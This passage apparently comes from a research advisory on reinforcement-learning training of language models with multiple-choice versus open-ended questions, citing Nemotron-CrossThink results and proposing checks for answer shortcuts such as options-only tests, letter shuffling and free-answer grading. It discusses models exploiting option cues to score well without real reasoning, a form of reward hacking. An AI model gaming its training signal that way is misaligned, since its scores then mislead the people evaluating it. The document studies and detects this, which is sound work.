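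Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, did run a controlled test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a mixture of open-ended and multiple-choice questions, then repeated the training with the options removed. They discarded items that made no sense without options, such as "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?", and open-ended items with reference answers longer than ten words. In a separate pair of runs on mostly multiple-choice data, the model had to give either the letter alone or the letter with the option's text. The scores are average accuracies (%):

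| Training format | Five general benchmarks | Two mathematics benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| All open-ended | 51.30 | 70.80 | 56.87 |
| Letter and option text | 49.18 | 63.60 | 53.30 |
| Letter only | 50.95 | 63.35 | 54.50 |

Removing the answer options raised the score by 1.21 points, which Akter and colleagues attribute to the loss of easy guesses. However, more than half of the gain comes from the two mathematics benchmarks, one of which has only 40 problems. On the five general benchmarks, the difference is 0.78 points. Guo and colleagues found the opposite ranking in medicine after curating the distractors, so neither format is clearly better in general. The ten-word limit would also exclude most of the team's explanatory answers.

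The letter-only result is relevant to Chen and colleagues' practice of asking for the value of the chosen option. Exact matching penalised responses that picked the right option but changed its wording slightly. If the team wants the model to copy an option's text, it should reward the letter and ignore small differences in the copied text.

More worryingly, when Akter and colleagues trained the model only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 48.3% to 22.0%. Training only on a synthetic multiple-choice set instead raised it to 54.2%, so the format alone can't be the cause of the drop. The MMLU questions, many of which mainly test recall, may have taught the model to answer with little reasoning, as in stage 4 of Med-RLVR, but the paper doesn't report whether this happened.

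### Checks for a small converted dataset

Before training, the team can test for shortcuts by hiding the questions and having the model choose from the options alone. On 200 four-option items, guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score above 31% suggests that the options reveal something about the answer. Reading the model's reasoning on those items would help to show whether it used knowledge of the subject or cues that need fixing. Because the items are new, the model is less likely to remember them from its earlier training.

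A program can find some cues without a model. For example, it can count how often the key is the longest option, which should happen by chance in about 50 of the 200 items. More than about 62 would be suspicious. The same count works for technical terms and cautious words such as "usually".

After training, the options-only test should use questions the model has not trained on. A high score on the training questions could just mean that the model remembers the text of the correct answers after hundreds of passes. With 50 held-out questions, the standard error is about 6 points, so only a score above about 37% would be clearly better than chance.

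Shuffling the options tests for a bias toward certain letters. The team can present each held-out item four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that always answers B gets exactly one of the four right every time. Its overall accuracy is 25%, the same as for random guessing, but a breakdown by letter shows that it is right only when the answer is B. A model that guesses independently each time would get all four right on only 0.4% of items, so a model that does so consistently is responding to the content of the options. It could still be relying on a cue such as length, because shuffling doesn't change which option is longest.

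Raman and colleagues tested for elimination by replacing one option in each item with "No other option is correct". In four-option items, this line replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time and a random distractor otherwise, so always choosing it would do no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose the line in only 58% of the items where the line was correct. In the rest it chose a wrong answer, as a model would if it picked the least bad option.

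The most important check is to remove the options. The model should answer the held-out questions in its own words before and after training, and an expert should grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If multiple-choice accuracy rose from 60% to 80% while free-answer accuracy stayed at 45%, exploitation would have risen from about 1 point to 21, and the training would have mainly taught the model to choose among the options.

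If that happens, the team could try delaying the options during training. The model would reason about the question and write an answer before the program showed it the options and asked for a single letter. The verifier would stay as simple, but the model could not reason through the options by elimination. Raman and colleagues used this arrangement only for testing, so a small pilot should come first.
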